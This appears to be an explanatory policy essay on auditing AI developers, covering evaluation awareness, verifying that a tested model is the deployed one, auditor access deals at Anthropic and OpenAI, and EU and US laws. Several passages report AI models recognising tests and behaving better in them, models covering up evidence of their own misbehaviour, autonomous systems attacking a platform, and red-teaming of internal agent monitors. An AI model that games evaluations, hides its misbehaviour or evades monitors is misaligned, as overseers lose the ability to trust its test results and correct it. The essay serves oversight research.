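In recent system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model, several developers have reported that models sometimes show signs of recognising an evaluation. A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and some models behave better when they do this. As with Volkswagen's cars, the tests then overstate how well the model behaves in use.

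People at Volkswagen set up the test recognition deliberately, but a language model could learn what a test looks like and how to behave in one without any employee intending it or knowing about it. It could learn this from its training text, which probably includes many descriptions of AI tests, and from further training on artificial tasks that reward good answers.

Here the second assumption fails, because the model behaves differently in use than it did in the test, even though the weights, the prompt and the filters may all be identical. Proving that the versions match therefore does not help. There is also no separate piece of code to find, and probably no incriminating email. Even so, a developer that discovers the behaviour and leaves it out of its safety report is concealing a known hazard. A developer could also deliberately train a model to recognise tests, and an auditor who saw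 only the model's answers would struggle to tell whether the behaviour was intended.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations where someone asks for it, but in only 0.5 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises four tests out of five, the auditor will measure a rate of 1.4 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5). Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but no closer to 5 per cent. As with the diesel cars, the auditor needs to test in conditions closer to real use, such as with tasks based on real conversations.

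A model's remarks about being tested are imperfect evidence of whether the test changed its behaviour. A model may mention a test and behave as it otherwise would, or it may behave differently without mentioning the test. If a developer trains a model to stop making these remarks, its test results will look more trustworthy whether or not its behaviour has changed.

### Tying a test to the deployed version

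The most exact way to compare two sets of weights is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. An auditor can record the hash of the tested model and later check it against the file the developer says it is using. A match proves that the two files are identical, but not that the company's servers are running that file. It also doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or router unless the auditor hashes those too. A mismatch may be harmless, because a copy stored at lower precision has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically.

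With attested hardware, an auditor can check remotely that a particular machine loaded the tested model. Some processors measure the software loaded into a protected area and sign the result with a secret key built into the chip. For this check to work, the measurement has to include the hash of the model's weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues' *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers substitution by smaller, unrelated or retrained models. According to Parikh, it concludes that software checks alone are unreliable and proposes protected hardware of this kind. The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences against tampering. A signed statement from one machine also doesn't cover requests that the router sends to another, so users would need a signature tied to each answer.

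A change log is less technical. The developer records every change to the weights, prompts, filters, tools and routing, with the date and preferably a hash. The log would have helped Kirgis and colleagues find out why an endpoint reversed its behaviour in two months. But the developer can leave changes out, and cannot record drift it has not noticed. Its descriptions can also mislead, as when Volkswagen described its 2014 software update as an improvement. An auditor can partly check the log by putting the same questions to the deployed version every week. If the answers shift and the log shows no change, the auditor can ask the developer to explain the shift.

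Auditors can test a model through ordinary user accounts, which is the nearest equivalent to buying an implant from a hospital. This tests the whole product, including components the auditors don't know about, and the developer can't easily prepare for it. Wang and colleagues showed that this is feasible, but they limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours and warned that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use. A developer might also spot the auditors' accounts from their unusual pattern of questions.

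A few accounts may not be representative either. If a company gave 5 per cent of its users a different version, there would be a 77 per cent chance that none of five randomly chosen accounts had it (0.95<sup>5</sup>). If the auditor does find a difference, they need the developer's internal records to tell whether it comes from new weights, a revised prompt or a filter.

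## What AI auditors are shown and what they can demand

An outsider who notices that a chatbot has changed usually needs the developer's records to find out why. As of late 2026, some leading AI developers show such records under private agreements to a few AI auditors, the outside bodies that examine their models, safeguards or safety claims. Governments hold almost all the enforceable rights to information.

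### Six evaluators at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. For the first review, in October 2025, METR read drafts with and without redactions, then obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. For its review of a February 2026 report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) at first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk, and then expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

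In these reviews METR worked mainly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive it. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

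### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November grant less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations with different assignments.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
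| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests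 for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

It matters who selects the evaluations an auditor sees. Suppose a developer has run 20, and three gave troubling results. An auditor who picks ten at random has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three. If the developer picks the ten, it can leave out all three. At OpenAI, the transcripts may partly compensate for this, but only if they cover evaluations that the company did not select.

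METR has more freedom within its assignment. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to look for and can test intermediate versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Access to staff is narrower still. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's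 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Who decides what the public reads

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

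METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and could compare it with the public one. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

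The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to two. This resembles a mild half-truth towards the public, but Anthropic did not deceive the auditor, because it gave METR the fuller version itself. METR was also free to disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

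OpenAI can likewise redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the complete report will go to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, do not let OpenAI request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the pilot.

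Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Attestation is useful because it makes the company answerable for a statement that might otherwise be one employee's impression. But under this rule an auditor could not have published what a Volkswagen employee revealed in August 2015 on the employee's word alone. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Readers then know that OpenAI was asked to confirm something, so they can learn more from its silence than from that of a heater maker who may never have run a test.

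An earlier METR exercise gave readers less information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and some unpublished information. The companies approved what METR disclosed about them, and any participant could leave silently. If one had left, the public could not have distinguished it from a company that never took part.

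### Auditors by 31 December

More auditors should soon be at work. In a White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes the accord as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

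The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who then sees very little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their existing evaluators to the accord, so the deadline may change nothing for them.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act grants much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

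Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and how much computing power it used. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A private auditor appointed this way would have public authority behind its requests, which METR does not have at Anthropic.

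A developer that refuses a request for information from the European Commission, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must specify what information it wants, so it could face the same difficulty as the British Board of Agrément, which could not ask for a fire test it did not know existed. The Commission would do better to request a list of every evaluation of a model, including abandoned ones, than particular reports.

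The AI Act uses notified bodies only for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI inside products that already need a notified body. They do not certify general-purpose models. Annex VII entitles them to full access to training, validation and test data as far as their task requires, and they must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient and they have given reasons. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

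The Commission also lets developers of general-purpose models demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree, with some exceptions, to use independent external evaluators for the models with the greatest potential risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both this code and the law in California.

### California, New York and Congress

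California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold could miss a capable model that a developer trained more efficiently.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models or about how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it reaches some of the literally true answers that *Bronston* left unpunished. The ban is not limited to statements made to officials, so it could apply to what a developer tells a private auditor. But it would not cover false claims about other matters, such as how often a chatbot flatters its users.

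SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later compare them. The law does not entitle an auditor to examine a model.

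The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000, so a company that gained more than that from a violation would still profit on average. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million, or an expected penalty of up to €30 million at the same odds.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 does not protect reports to private auditors. A sales representative like Arconic's Colin Southgate would have to rely on general whistleblower law. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that employees have the right to report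 to government agencies, and it offers them an anonymous internal line. The whistleblower organisation AIWI warns in a guide that existing statutes may not cover some safety concerns, especially outside California.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

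In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals but had passed none of them, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to product certification because it would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

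### The AI equivalent of each right

Each right that would have exposed the four manufacturers has a counterpart in AI auditing. In the table, a right is "granted" if a law provides it, "voluntary" if at least one leading developer allows it by agreement, and "absent" if neither is true.

| Right over a manufacturer | AI equivalent | Private auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and stock records | Training and compute records | Voluntary, in part | Granted in the EU |
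| Samples from the market | Tests of the deployed version | Voluntary, within terms of service | Granted in the EU |
| Source code and settings | Weights, code, prompts and raw reasoning | Voluntary, in part | Granted in the EU |
| Every test run | All evaluation runs, including discarded ones | Voluntary for some; absent as a full list | Granted in the EU, on a specific request |
| Presence when the specimen is built | Presence during training | Voluntary | Absent |
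| Direct access to engineers | Interviews with staff | Voluntary, often restricted | Absent from the AI Act |
| Prior notice of design changes | Notice of new or modified models | Voluntary | Granted in California, by the time of release |
| Complaint and incident data | Internal incident reports | Voluntary | Granted for serious incidents |
| Protected reporting by staff | The same | Absent | Granted in the EU and, for some staff, in California |
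| Power to refuse or withdraw a certificate | Power to stop a release | Absent | Withdrawal possible in the EU; no prior approval |

Compute records would allow a kind of mass balance, in which an auditor compares the chip-hours available with those accounted for. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips running for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Its declared work accounts for 15 million, and idle time and repairs for 2 million. The auditor can then ask about the other 4.6 million, which might have gone into an undeclared model. But an evaluation uses much less compute than a training run. One that used 1,000 chip-hours would be less than 0.005 per cent of the total, so the developer could discard the result without leaving a visible gap in the records.

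To find discarded evaluations, auditors would need a log in which the developer's systems automatically record each run when it starts, before anyone knows the result. If the auditors held a copy, employees could not later delete an entry unnoticed. Employees could still run the evaluation on a computer that the log doesn't cover, much as Arconic could have used a second laboratory, but more people would have to help hide it.

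Incident reports and interviews would help show what the developer already knows. The laws mostly cover serious incidents, but the first warning is often a minor one, such as a model's failed attempt to get round a restriction. An employee may also know that colleagues dismissed a bad result as a technical fault, but an auditor who can speak only to people the company has approved may never meet that employee.

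### The case for deeper access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, made an early case for giving auditors more access. An auditor with black-box access can only send questions to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also study the weights and internal calculations, search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and retrain the model slightly to see whether it has dangerous abilities it does not normally display. The paper also asks for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For security, it suggests letting auditors work on the developer's premises, as they now do at Anthropic and OpenAI.

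Miles Brundage and colleagues developed the idea in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four assurance levels, from limited audits of a system over a short period to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much to trust a favourable audit. None of the access agreements of late 2026 comes close to the highest level, because the developer still controls part of what the auditor sees or publishes.

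Another argument is about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its public release, by which time the company's own staff might have been using it for a long time. In 2026, autonomous systems run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

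Auditors have also found faults using the access they already have. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, had also found vulnerabilities. Both companies presumably wanted to know about their weaknesses, so the exercises are evidence that access helps auditors find mistakes. They are weaker evidence of how well access would work against a company with something to hide.

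### Security, secrecy, cost and trust

Each additional person with access to a developer's systems gives thieves another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. The risk depends on the kind of access. An auditor who reads files on a company laptop in the developer's office creates much less risk than one who takes home a copy of the weights.

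Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because an auditor remembers what she has read. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which compete with each other. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and discussing the most sensitive projects only by code name among the researchers directly involved. Such precautions can justify showing an auditor a secret that the public can't see, but not hiding it from the auditor as well.

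The direct cost of a small team is modest, since Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two person-years. A whole profession would cost far more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture, much as PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, but according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, but an unpaid auditor can still fear losing its access.

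Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second objection is stronger. METR's willingness to publish disagreements suggests that it is reasonably independent in practice, but Anthropic could still end its access.

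A further objection is that auditors have no settled standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing has outpaced the science. Researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions for evaluators, which Transluce will use to document how it worked, but these do not define what makes a model safe. Cotra's point is a good reason not to treat an audit as a certificate of safety, but auditors can already check simpler matters, such as whether a report left out some of the evaluations.

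There also seems to be no public evidence that a leading developer has deceived an outside safety auditor as PIP did. That is a reason for caution about accusing anyone, and about requiring burdensome checks against a danger nobody has demonstrated. But the lack of evidence is a weaker sign of honesty than it may appear, because these auditors have had close access for only a few months and a successful deception would leave no public trace. Routine checks that take little effort, such as a complete log of evaluations, are justified even without suspicion, and an honest developer would benefit from being able to prove that it had left nothing out.

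### Where the product analogy breaks down

A notified body compares an implant with a written specification, so whether PIP's gel complied had a definite answer. Most AI auditors have no comparable specification and issue no certificate that a developer needs before release. They usually publish an opinion about risk, so they cannot pressure a developer as California's regulator pressured Volkswagen when it threatened to withhold approval from the company's new cars.

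An AI model can also be dangerous before it is released. A diesel car does not pollute the streets until it leaves the factory, but a developer's staff may give an unreleased model access to code and computers as soon as it is useful. An audit that starts at the point of sale would miss this internal use.

Product certification also relies on the manufacturer knowing its product better than anyone else. AI developers know more than their auditors about the training, the tests and the internal incidents, but they often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. A developer could therefore hand over every record it has and still unknowingly mislead the auditor. A duty to disclose known hazards would not help in that case, but access to the model itself might.

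AI auditors have one advantage over the TÜV Rheinland inspectors who visited PIP's factory. A developer's computers can record every step a model takes during training and testing, and an auditor can search millions of these records or run the same model again under different conditions. The inspectors could not go back over an ordinary working day at the factory to see which drums the workers had used.
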